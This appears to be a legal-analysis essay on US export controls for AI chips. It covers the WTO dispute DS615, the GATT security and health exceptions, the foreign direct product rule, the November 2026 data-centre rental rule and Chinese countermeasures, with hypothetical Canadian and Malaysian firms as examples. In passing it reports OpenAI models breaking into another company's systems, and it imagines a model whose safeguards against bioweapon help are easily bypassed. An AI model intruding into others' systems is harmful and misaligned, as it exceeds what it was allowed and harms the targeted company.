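The dispute has not moved beyond talks. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending and shows no panel. China could have requested a panel after 60 days. The United States could have blocked the first request but not a second. The Brussels Times' *EU challenges Chinese patent court powers in pivotal WTO dispute* (2026) describes this rule in another case.

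China has therefore chosen to wait, though it still objects. In June 2026 its commerce ministry again accused the United States of abusing export controls, according to *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (People's Daily, 2026). China may be waiting partly because it restricts exports too, including minerals used in chipmaking, and might have trouble defending its own controls if a panel read the security exception narrowly.

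### Does a chip ban breach the two duties?

Jaffe's *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026) gives the fullest analysis of DS615 and concludes that China's case is a close call. He thinks the American controls look like breaches of both articles, but finds almost no rulings to confirm it.

The nearest precedent is from 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required export licences for eastern Europe that it did not require elsewhere. The other members hardly discussed whether this broke Article I. Cuba's delegate argued that they did not need to decide, because the security exception overrode that article, and Czechoslovakia lost by 17 votes to one. The vote supports the American defence but does not show that unequal licensing complies with Article I.

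Jaffe also cites a later dispute over China's limits on rare earth exports, in which the United States, the European Union and Japan did not invoke Article I. He suggests that states may not consider Article I suitable for challenging export controls. A simpler explanation is that China's quotas limited exports to foreign buyers generally, so the complainants had little discrimination between countries to challenge.

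The rulings on Article XI are more useful. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had restricted semiconductor exports by taking up to three months to issue licences. In 1999 a WTO panel held, in a case about Indian imports, that any licence officials may refuse is a restriction. BIS may refuse a chip licence, so its licensing system seems to be a restriction too, even for H200 chips, since officials can still refuse a licence under case-by-case review.

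Jaffe suggests the United States could reply that "export licences" in Article XI means licences used to share out a quota. But the article lists quotas and licences separately, which makes this reading awkward. He also cites a ruling on Chinese raw materials, in which the panel accepted that a state may use licences to carry out a restriction that another part of GATT justifies, provided officials do not have undefined discretion. That helps the United States only if the security exception justifies the restriction. Jaffe therefore seems a little too cautious about Article XI, and the harder question is whether the United States has a defence.

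### "Which it considers necessary"

Under Article XXI(b), a state may depart from its GATT duties when "it considers" this necessary to protect its "essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken during "war or other emergency in international relations".

For seventy years states avoided asking a panel how much discretion the words "it considers" give a government. Ukraine raised the question by bringing *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After the crisis of 2014, Russia had restricted the movement of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that it alone could decide whether the exception applied, and that the panel had no power to review that decision.

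*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the panel's 2019 report. The panel identified three possible readings. The state might judge only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or even whether one of the three headings applies. The panel rejected the last reading because the headings are meant to limit the state's discretion, and they could not do so if the state decided for itself whether it had met them.

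The drafting history supports this. In 1947 the American delegate said his country had avoided a broad exception for security interests because it "would permit anything under the sun".

The panel let the state judge its own interests and what it must do to protect them, as long as it acts in good faith. A panel will still check that the action has some plausible connection with the interest. Russia passed this test, but Saudi Arabia partly failed it in 2020, under an identical exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. Saudi Arabia had not applied criminal penalties to a broadcaster that pirated a Qatari network's programmes, and the panel in that case could not see how this protected Saudis from terrorism and extremism.

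Jaffe expects the American chip controls to pass, since keeping advanced chips out of China could plausibly hold back its army. A panel would probably not ask whether the controls are wise or whether milder ones would be enough. The test is generous but stricter than the one American courts apply to the Entity List, because a panel must at least be satisfied that one of the headings fits.

### "Supplying a military establishment"

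The heading on military supplies covers arms, and also other goods traded "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". No panel has applied it. Jaffe considers it the best defence for the American chip controls, because it does not require a crisis. A panel suggested in 2022 that no crisis is required, when it contrasted this heading with the one on emergencies.

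The words "for the purpose of" are difficult to apply. If a laboratory works for the army, selling it chips may count as indirect military supply. If it sells chatbots to the public, the government has to argue that the chips, or what the laboratory makes with them, will reach the army anyway. Czechoslovakia warned in 1949 that this kind of argument could cover almost any goods, since "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential".

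Jaffe discusses a test that the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda proposed in 2021. Its factors are how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how sensitive and widely used they are, and whether there is military tension with the other country. Reports that Chinese military bodies have obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls would help the United States on the first factor.

Listed developers would fare differently under the test. BIS has accused the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence of defence work, and those accusations would fit the heading if BIS could support them. Its one-sentence case against Zhipu is closer to the "war potential" that worried Czechoslovakia.

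China might never see better evidence, because Article XXI(a) allows a state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The United States could therefore rely on the security exception without disclosing the listing committee's file, although a panel might then doubt that the heading it invokes applies.

### "War or other emergency in international relations"

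The 2019 panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defence, military interests or public order. The panel readily found an emergency between Russia and Ukraine.

The United States lost under this heading in a group of cases and then in another case, all decided in December 2022. In the group, China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The panels accepted that a state may worry about military supplies and critical infrastructure, but did not consider those worries an emergency.

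In *US – Origin Marking*, Hong Kong challenged a requirement to label its goods as Chinese. The United States cited China's erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy and of human rights there. The panel required a situation "of the utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds*, the panel found that events had not reached that threshold and noted that the United States was still cooperating with Hong Kong and China.

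Kim (2025), writing about American chip subsidies, reads the panels as limiting the exception to war or a complete severance of relations. That makes the test slightly too strict, because a near-breakdown in relations would also meet it. On either reading, the United States would have trouble meeting the test in a dispute over Chinese developers. Reuters' sources said the administration delayed listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, which makes it hard to claim that relations have almost collapsed.

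### The American view that each state judges for itself

The United States has never accepted that WTO panels may review a country's use of the national security exception, even when another country is the defendant. In 2019 it supported Russia's right to judge for itself whether the exception applied, despite condemning Russia's actions in Ukraine. It also supported Japan against South Korea, as Inside U.S. Trade reported in *U.S. says WTO cannot review Japan's use of national security exception*.

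Pagán mainly objected that the 2022 rulings suggest a state may not act "until after irreparable damage is done" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says*). This is a reasonable complaint about the requirement of a near-breakdown in relations, but it is less fair to the 2019 panel, which included latent conflict and heightened tension, both of which come before the damage.

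In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to adopt its reading of the security exception as a binding interpretation. Its paper, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), proposes that each state decide both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the headings applies. A panel would only note that the state had invoked the exception. The paper argues that litigation is futile because no state will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. Members can adopt such an interpretation by a three-quarters majority. They made no decision on reform at a General Council meeting in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

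The proposal would make the exception very easy to abuse. Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, reports that the United States used its "political matters" formula to dismiss complaints from Canada and China about ordinary tariffs. If a state can escape its duties by mentioning security, those duties seem to require nothing of it, as the American delegate feared in 1947.

The Biden administration proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024, but it would have let the affected state bring a "non-violation" claim, which is a claim that a measure, even if lawful, has deprived the state of benefits it could expect from the treaty. The WTO would then help to work out a fair rebalancing, without reviewing the security judgement. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this. The refused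 developer would gain little, because the rebalancing could take the form of lower tariffs on unrelated goods from its country, such as furniture.

### A refusal based only on safety

Suppose Larkspur, the Canadian developer, has no military customers and has never bought a smuggled chip. American officials test its newest model and find that it gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. BIS refuses Larkspur all advanced chips for these reasons alone, and Canada complains to the WTO.

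Canada would probably establish a breach of Article XI. The United States could not easily defend the breach under the heading on military supplies. That heading concerns the purpose of the trade, which here is to supply chips to a civilian company, even though a hostile army might misuse Larkspur's model.

The heading on emergencies is not much more useful to the state. A dangerous model in Toronto does not amount to a breakdown in relations between the United States and Canada. The answer might change if the model had already caused serious disorder in several countries, or if Canada were shielding a laboratory whose systems were attacking American hospitals. But the state must act "in time of" the emergency, and it refuses chips on safety grounds in order to act before one occurs. Pagán's complaint about irreparable damage is strongest here.

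A United Nations Security Council decision could solve the problem, because Article XXI(c) lets states carry out their duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. Without such a decision, the security exception offers little help to a state whose only concern is that the AI itself is dangerous.

### The exception for life and health

Article XX(b) permits measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". The panel decides whether a measure is necessary, because the article does not contain the words "which it considers". The panel weighs how much the measure helps against how much it restricts trade, and considers whether a milder one would work as well.

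France won under this exception in 2001, when the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, upheld its ban on asbestos against a challenge by Canada. The body accepted that France could aim to stop the spread of the risk altogether, and that a government may rely on the views of a respected minority of scientists. The United States could therefore act against Larkspur even if experts disagreed about the test results, provided the tests were competent.

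However, refusing chips is harder to justify than banning asbestos, because a chip, unlike asbestos, is harmful only if Larkspur uses it to build something dangerous. The model that failed the tests would keep running on the chips Larkspur already has, so the United States would have to show that Larkspur's next model was likely to be dangerous too, and that the refusal would make that model much harder to train. If Larkspur could rent the same computing power from a cloud company, the refusal would contribute very little to preventing that danger.

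Canada would also suggest milder measures, such as selling the chips on condition that outside experts test each new model, or asking Canada to regulate Larkspur. The best American reply is that such a condition is hard to enforce once the chips are in Toronto. That reply would be weaker if Canada had competent inspectors and was willing to send them in.

In January 2026, a panel rejected a US argument about necessity under another part of Article XX, according to ABC Color's *EEUU apela y deja en el limbo la disputa con China* (2026). The United States had defended tax credits for American-made clean technology as protecting public morals, because they encouraged people to care about climate change. The panel ruled that it had not shown the credits were necessary for this purpose. A refusal based on proper safety tests would be much easier to defend.

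Article XX(d) of GATT permits measures necessary to secure compliance with a state's laws, so a government might use it to justify refusing to supply a developer caught with smuggled chips. But the law that the developer broke must be consistent with GATT. If that law is the chip control, the government must first justify the control, probably under the security exception.

### What if equally dangerous firms at home keep their chips?

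Even a necessary measure fails under Article XX if the state applies it unfairly. The article's opening words forbid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. The Appellate Body has said that a state can discriminate in this sense by favouring its own firms or by treating one foreign country worse than another.

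The United States lost a case on this ground in 2005. Antigua had challenged the US ban on internet gambling, which the United States defended as protecting public morals under the equivalent exception for services. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary. But an American statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that the ban applied equally to foreign and domestic companies.

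Brazil had a similar problem in 2007. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres because waste tyres catch fire and breed the mosquitoes that spread dengue. Health grounds could in principle justify the ban, but Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc. Their tyres were no safer, so the exemption had nothing to do with health.

Canada would rely on both cases. If an American laboratory with an equally dangerous model could buy as many chips as it liked, Canada would argue that the United States was protecting its own industry. It might cite the official hacking tests of July 2026, in which the strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off, did better than Kimi K3. A rule based only on a model's abilities would therefore affect American developers first.

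The best American defence is that the same conditions do not prevail at home. The government can inspect an American laboratory and act directly against its models, as it did against Anthropic's in June 2026. It has no such power over Larkspur, so withholding chips may be its only way to influence the company.

This is a good argument if the government uses its domestic powers. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the public response was mainly letters and inquiries. A panel might reasonably ask why a Canadian company that had merely failed a test should lose its chips. The United States would also have to consider what Canada was doing about Larkspur, because good Canadian oversight would remove much of the difference.

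Trade law would probably let a state refuse a developer if the state published a standard for what counts as dangerous, applied the same tests to everyone, and placed comparable limits on domestic developers that failed them. The limits need not be identical. For example, an American laboratory might keep its chips but have to stop training one model until it fixed the problem.

The security exception does not prohibit arbitrary discrimination, although an early draft did. *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018) reproduces a version that listed security among the general exceptions, which carry that prohibition. The negotiators later moved security to its own article and left the prohibition out. A state that fears a rival's army can therefore supply its own laboratories and refuse the rival's, as long as it acts in good faith. This is sensible for military goods, since no state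 should have to disarm itself before it may refuse to arm an enemy. But it also gives a government worried about dangerous AI a reason to describe the problem as military.

### What a ruling could achieve

A state that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If the losing state appeals, the panel's report therefore does not become binding, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

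In China's clean-energy case, for example, the panel recommended that the United States withdraw the tax credits by 1 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The United States appealed in February, which stalls the case unless the two sides settle or agree to arbitration. After the Hong Kong ruling, an American spokesman said his government "does not intend to remove the marking requirement", The Spokesman-Review reported.

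Winning DS615 would thus be very unlikely to get a Chinese developer any chips. It might help China persuade other governments that the American controls are unlawful, which could matter when the United States asks them to adopt similar controls. So far, though, China has gained more by retaliating without the WTO's permission. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have both military and industrial uses. In November 2025 the United States agreed to pause for a year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. In exchange, China agreed to ease some of its mineral controls.

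Some other states can still get a final ruling against each other. China and the European Union belong to an arrangement whose members accept arbitration in place of the missing appeals. In July 2025, an arbitrator ruled for the EU in a dispute over Chinese patent courts. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling chipmaking machines to a Chinese company, China could pursue the case to a binding decision. Canada belongs to the arrangement too, but the United States does not, so Canada could not use it to help Larkspur.

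Even a binding decision would come late for a developer. The WTO can tell a state to change its rules and, if the state refuses, let the winning country raise tariffs. It does not normally order compensation for past losses, and it never awards damages to a company. If Larkspur had missed two years of training by then, it would bear the loss itself.

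## Can one state make companies in other countries join the refusal?

The United States can often make foreign companies join the refusal, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology and a company that breaks American rules may lose access to it. It is less clear whether international law allows this. China has responded with laws that let its companies sue those who comply, so a data centre in a third country may be sued if it follows the American rules and lose access to American technology if it doesn't.

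### How a foreign-made product falls under American rules

American export rules cover goods made in the United States, goods shipped from there, and foreign goods with more than a set share of American content. That share is usually 25%, or 10% for sanctioned countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. The foreign direct product rule can also cover a product that has no American parts and has never entered the United States, because of the technology its maker used.

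A supplier applying the rule first checks how the item was made. The rule can apply if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It can also apply if the factory, or an essential machine in it, is itself a product of such technology. The rule can therefore cover every chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with even one American-designed machine.

The supplier then considers what kind of item it is. The rule has nine versions, and most cover only types of product that the US government has identified as sensitive. The version for advanced computing, for example, covers AI chips above certain performance levels.

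The last step is to check where the item is going and who will receive it. Some versions of the rule apply only to certain destinations, but the one for AI chips applies worldwide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS kept that scope in November 2026. A covered chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server.

An item that meets all the conditions is "subject to" the American regulations but does not always need a licence. An AI chip going from Taiwan to a French university is subject to them but normally needs no licence. To send the same chip to a laboratory in Beijing, the Taiwanese seller needs an American licence.

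BIS enforces the rule against foreign companies. Between 2020 and 2024 the German company Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence. The sensors go into ordinary products such as smartphones. Bosch reported the sales itself and agreed in June 2026 to pay a penalty of about $36 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

The rule can also apply to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" American rules, and advised companies to check that the supplier had every necessary authorisation (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS worried that Chinese firms had designed or made the chips with American technology they were not allowed to use.

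### What footnote 4 adds to a listing

An ordinary Entity List entry restricts only items that are already subject to American regulations. Footnote 4 extends those regulations to more foreign-made items. It covers an item made with the relevant American technology regardless of what the item is, even if nobody considers it sensitive.

For the rule to apply, the supplier must know, or have good reason to know, that a party listed under footnote 4 is involved in the sale, for example as buyer, middleman or final user. The rule also covers items the supplier knows will go into something such a party makes or orders. BIS uses footnote 4 mainly for companies connected with supercomputers and AI. Similar rules apply to Huawei and its affiliates under footnote 1, and to certain companies involved in chipmaking under footnote 5.

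The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has footnote 4 on its entry, while Zhipu does not. A South Korean firm that uses American machines to make a simple networking chip with no American parts would need a licence to sell it to the Academy, but probably not to Zhipu. The footnote makes little difference for the best AI chips, because the worldwide rule already covers them.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

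The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to companies that rent out chips they own, as well as to those that sell chips. It covers rentals to customers that are based in China or another embargoed country, or that have a parent company there. It also covers rentals to customers from elsewhere if they are training or providing models for one of these companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

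They can rent up to 12 million units of "total processing performance" without a licence. A chip's score is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800, which is why 758 of them just exceed the limit.

This limit is low. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale. An analyst at the rating agency S&P estimated that 12 million units correspond to about one megawatt of electrical capacity, so most data centres would be covered (Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, in Japanese). He also said that Chinese companies rent many of the large data centres in South-East Asia.

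An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between two buildings if the buildings share work as a single system. It is not entirely clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all the covered customers together, as the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad notes in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026).

A data centre operator may need a licence even if the chips never move. If it bought them for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. This applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and to American companies that run data centres abroad. Sellers that ship covered chips without a licence must now warn buyers that such a change will need permission.

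BIS argues that enough rented computing power could help a hostile government design weapons, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. It considers licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

### The deadline of 17 February 2027

Data centres that were already serving these customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that BIS issued guidance on 1 December confirming a deadline of 17 February 2027 for some operators, again with case-by-case review. AnJie Broad stresses that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

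The consequences for an operator that misses the deadline are less clear. BIS wrote only that such an operator would "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. AnJie Broad thinks BIS could treat continued service as an unauthorised change of use and impose a fine, stop supplies or put the operator on the Entity List. Even if BIS could not legally punish the operator for the service itself, it could make it very hard for the operator to buy more chips.

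Applying also carries a risk, because an operator with one big Chinese tenant may have to describe in its application something that BIS regards as a past violation. BIS maintains that its earlier rules already required a licence for chips when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it told companies in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about such past arrangements contestable.

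### Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex

On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List. The best known was Megaspeed International. The others were Swiftdata and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, both in Singapore; Megaspeed's Thai company; and MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, all listed under Malaysia.

BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason for all seven and did not describe any specific violation by Apex, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, told the paper it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

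Two of the other companies had defended themselves before the listing. On 12 November, Megaspeed said it took its export duties "extremely seriously" and had hired an American law firm to check its compliance independently. On 16 November, MSFusion denied having ownership links with Megaspeed or being under anyone else's control. Tom's Hardware nevertheless describes the other six companies as Megaspeed affiliates, which is at least misleading about Apex.

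Ma Jihua, an analyst quoted in Global Times, complained that the United States increasingly restricts companies for presumed risks instead of proven violations. These listings do rest on presumed risks, but the Entity List has always allowed that. A stronger objection is that BIS did not explain why Apex posed a risk. If the reason was simply its Chinese parent, the existing licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents already addressed that risk.

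None of the seven entries carries footnote 4. Chris McGuire criticised the omission and suggested that it might be an oversight or a deliberate attempt to limit the restrictions. The worldwide rule covers the best chips, so he seems to be wrong that the omission leaves Megaspeed free to buy them. But it may let Megaspeed keep buying some weaker AI processors, networking chips and other foreign-made equipment. Data centres need these too, so footnote 4 would have made the listing noticeably stricter.

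### Which links let a state regulate conduct abroad?

International law generally expects a state to have some recognised connection with the conduct it regulates. The most obvious is territory, since a state can regulate what happens within its borders. It can also regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad.

Two other connections are more controversial. The effects principle lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect on its territory. The protective principle lets it regulate foreign conduct directed against its security or a few other basic interests. Standard examples are spying on the state and counterfeiting its currency.

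A Malaysian company renting Taiwanese-made chips to a Chinese developer is not an American national or acting on American territory. The effect on the United States is remote, because the developer must first train a model and someone must then use it against American interests. The United States therefore has to rely mainly on the protective principle, unless the American technology in the chips is a sufficient connection.

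In 1982, European governments rejected an American attempt to make companies in Europe join its sanctions against the Soviet Union. The United States had forbidden foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology under licence, to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a state cannot regulate companies or people abroad because they hold goods or technology that originated there. A court in The Hague ordered a Dutch company with an American parent to deliver goods it had withheld because of the American ban. The United States lifted the restrictions that November.

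The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. Teter's *Out of Control*, a 2026 article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, describes it as uncontroversial until 2019, when it still applied mainly to military items and satellites. The pipeline dispute suggests that the underlying idea was controversial much earlier, but Teter is right that the rule has expanded a great deal since 2020.

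### Teter's case against the rule

Teter accepts that the protective principle covers a narrow rule, such as one that keeps military goods from military users or targets a few plainly dangerous companies. Teter objects to the Entity List versions (footnotes 1, 4 and 5), which could stop a European carmaker from selling a listed company a sedan that nobody thinks is dangerous. If the United States thought such products were a threat, Teter argues, it would have put them on its control list.

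Teter also doubts that the government is acting in good faith. The Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended it after talks in which China agreed to suspend new restrictions on rare earths and magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). Teter takes this as evidence that the rule was an economic bargaining chip.

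Teter expected the Affiliates Rule to return in November 2026, but a notice listed in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* indicates that BIS extended the suspension.

The argument from American law begins with the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the President control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Teter reads this phrase as a limit, so BIS cannot create jurisdiction over a foreign product merely by writing a rule about it. The Act also states that controls the United States imposes alone should be limited to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. Where a statute allows it, American courts prefer a reading that does not break international law.

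### The best reply

The strongest defence of the rule is that the United States may refuse to supply its own technology, so it may also set conditions on supplying it. A foreign chipmaker that wants American machines can accept those conditions or buy elsewhere. On this view the United States is setting terms for the use of something people need from American companies, not claiming power over every product in the world.

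This argument is good when the buyer knew the terms, but much weaker when the United States changes them later. Footnote 4 applied to factories that had already installed American machines, and the November 2026 rule applies to data centres that had already bought their chips. An operator that receives the new warning with its next shipment will have accepted the condition, but one that bought chips in 2024 had been told by BIS that renting out computing capacity was outside its regulations.

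The protective principle also gives the United States a better case for AI chips than for sedans. Unlike footnote 4, the worldwide advanced-chip rule covers only a sensitive product. Teter's main objection therefore does not apply to the rule that matters most to AI developers, at least when a developer works with a rival's army. It would be harder to argue that a purely commercial chatbot company in China acts against American security.

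The bargain over rare earths does not prove bad faith either. As with the delay in listing DeepSeek, the government may have thought that the alternative, in this case losing access to rare earths, would harm American security more than giving up the measures it traded. But the more often it trades such measures for ordinary commercial benefits, the less believable this explanation becomes.

On the statute, the government can reply that the Act expressly mentions control of items by "foreign persons", and that Congress passed it in 2018 knowing that the foreign direct product rule had existed for decades. The ruling against Changji Esquel also makes a successful challenge unlikely. Teter criticises that ruling but concedes that a lawsuit would probably fail and that foreign governments have no effective court to sue in. The statutory argument is stronger against the November rule's provisions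 on renting, because supplying computing capacity is a service and the Act is about items.

### How China answers

China's commerce ministry created its "unreliable entity list" in 2020. The ministry can list a foreign company for endangering China's security, or for discriminating against a Chinese company or cutting off normal dealings with it. It can then ban the foreign company from trading with China or investing there. In February 2025 the ministry listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. PVH had a strong legal reason to avoid the cotton, because American law bans imports made with forced labour and presumes that goods from Xinjiang are made that way.

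China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is a more direct threat to a company that complies with American rules. Article 12 forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese company harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court for compensation and an order to stop. After the American warning about Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025, the commerce ministry said that anyone who helped enforce it might be breaking this law.

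In December 2024, China also banned exports of certain minerals to the United States in response to new chip controls and the addition of 140 entities to the Entity List, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). China warned that it would hold companies in other countries liable if they passed the banned materials on.

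In October 2025 China went further and announced licence requirements for some foreign-made goods that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths or are made with Chinese rare-earth technology. These requirements closely resembled the American rule, and were among the restrictions that China suspended after the talks. The United States would find it hard to object in principle to China regulating a factory in Texas because it uses Chinese magnets, since the United States regulates factories in Taiwan because they use American technology.

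In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover putting a restricted Chinese model on servers abroad, but it would not cover foreigners' use of the model through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public. The draft would give China some control over what its developers do in overseas data centres, but it does not directly penalise obeying American rules.

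### Why Europe's blocking statute would not help

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions that penalised European companies for dealing with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws named in its annex unless the European Commission gives them permission. It also lets them recover losses caused by those laws, and bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws.

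A 2021 case shows how hard such a law is to apply. Telekom Deutschland had ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. Judges must also consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company too much.

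The annex mainly covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and does not include the chip controls. A German data centre can therefore turn away a Chinese developer to comply with the November rule without breaching the statute. The EU could add the chip controls to the annex, but European governments have mixed feelings about those controls, since the Netherlands itself restricts exports of advanced chipmaking machines.

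### A Malaysian data centre between two laws

Suppose a Malaysian company called Selat owns a data centre in Johor with 2,000 H100 chips, which it bought in 2024. It rents all of them to a Beijing developer that is not on any American list, under a contract that runs until 2029. The chips have a combined score of almost 32 million, well over the limit.

Selat applies for a licence. If BIS grants it by 17 February 2027, Selat can carry on. If BIS refuses or has not decided by then, Selat could ignore the deadline and keep its tenant, since American officials cannot enter the building and switch off the servers. But BIS could put Selat on the Entity List, and Selat already needs an American licence for new advanced chips, because exports of these chips to Malaysia and four other countries now require one. Without replacement chips, Selat would not stay competitive for long.

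Selat could instead cut the developer back to 757 chips. That would probably satisfy the American rule, but the developer would lose more than half of the computing power it had paid for. If Selat ended the service, the developer would lose all of it.

In either case the developer can sue for breach of contract. A well-drafted contract would let Selat stop the service when American export rules require it. Without such a clause, Selat may struggle to argue that the service has become illegal, because Malaysian law still allows it.

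The developer can also sue in China under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It would argue that the November rule discriminates against Chinese companies, that Selat carried it out, and that the developer lost months of training time. Selat could reply that the rule covers 22 countries and Macau and is not aimed only at China. A Chinese court would probably not accept that argument, given the commerce ministry's position on the Ascend warning.

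A Chinese judgment would hurt Selat more if it did business in China. If it has no property or customers there, the developer would have to ask a Malaysian court to enforce the judgment, which would be slow and uncertain. If Selat has an office in Shenzhen and several other Chinese tenants, a Chinese court could seize its assets in China, and the commerce ministry could put it on the unreliable entity list. The American threat is more serious for most operators because nobody else can supply enough advanced chips, but an operator with mainly Chinese customers might lose its business whichever country it obeys.

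The developer's contract claim against Selat would be much weaker if Malaysia itself prohibited the service, because Selat could then tell a Malaysian court that it was obeying its own country's law. The day after the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that it would advise data centres not to provide space or services to the seven companies. The trade minister had also said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes. However, the ministry's advice does not prohibit the service, and Selat's tenant is not one of the seven.

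The United States has good reason to pressure governments as well as companies. BIS has warned that countries which tolerate evasion of the November rule may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status under American export rules. It also offers rewards. In July 2026 it upgraded the United Arab Emirates' status and allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, citing military cooperation and promised investment in American data centres.

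## Must states be impartial between AI developers?

International law imposes no general duty on states to treat AI developers alike. A state may refuse to deal with a foreign company for almost any reason unless a treaty obliges it to trade. The law of war once required states outside a war to be impartial between the two sides. Lawyers later argued that this duty ended when states outlawed aggressive war, because outside states could then treat the aggressor as a lawbreaker. No comparable rule exists for AI, although researchers have drafted one.

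### How neutrality worked

The Yale law professors Hathaway and Shapiro (2022) describe the older law of neutrality in *Supplying Arms to Ukraine is Not an Act of War*. Armies could not fight on a neutral state's territory or force it to join the war, and the neutral state could keep trading with both sides. In return, it had to favour neither. If it refused one side goods that it sold to the other, the disfavoured side could treat it as an enemy, even though it had taken no part in the fighting.

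A Hague Convention of 1907 did not require neutral states to stop private companies from selling arms to the states at war, or to stop those states from using neutral telegraph cables. But any restriction a neutral state did impose had to apply to both sides, so it could not ban arms sales to only one of them.

Hathaway and Shapiro explain that states then had a legal right to go to war over wrongs done to them, and that an outside state that discriminated between the warring sides interfered with that right. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, most of the world's states renounced war as an instrument of national policy.

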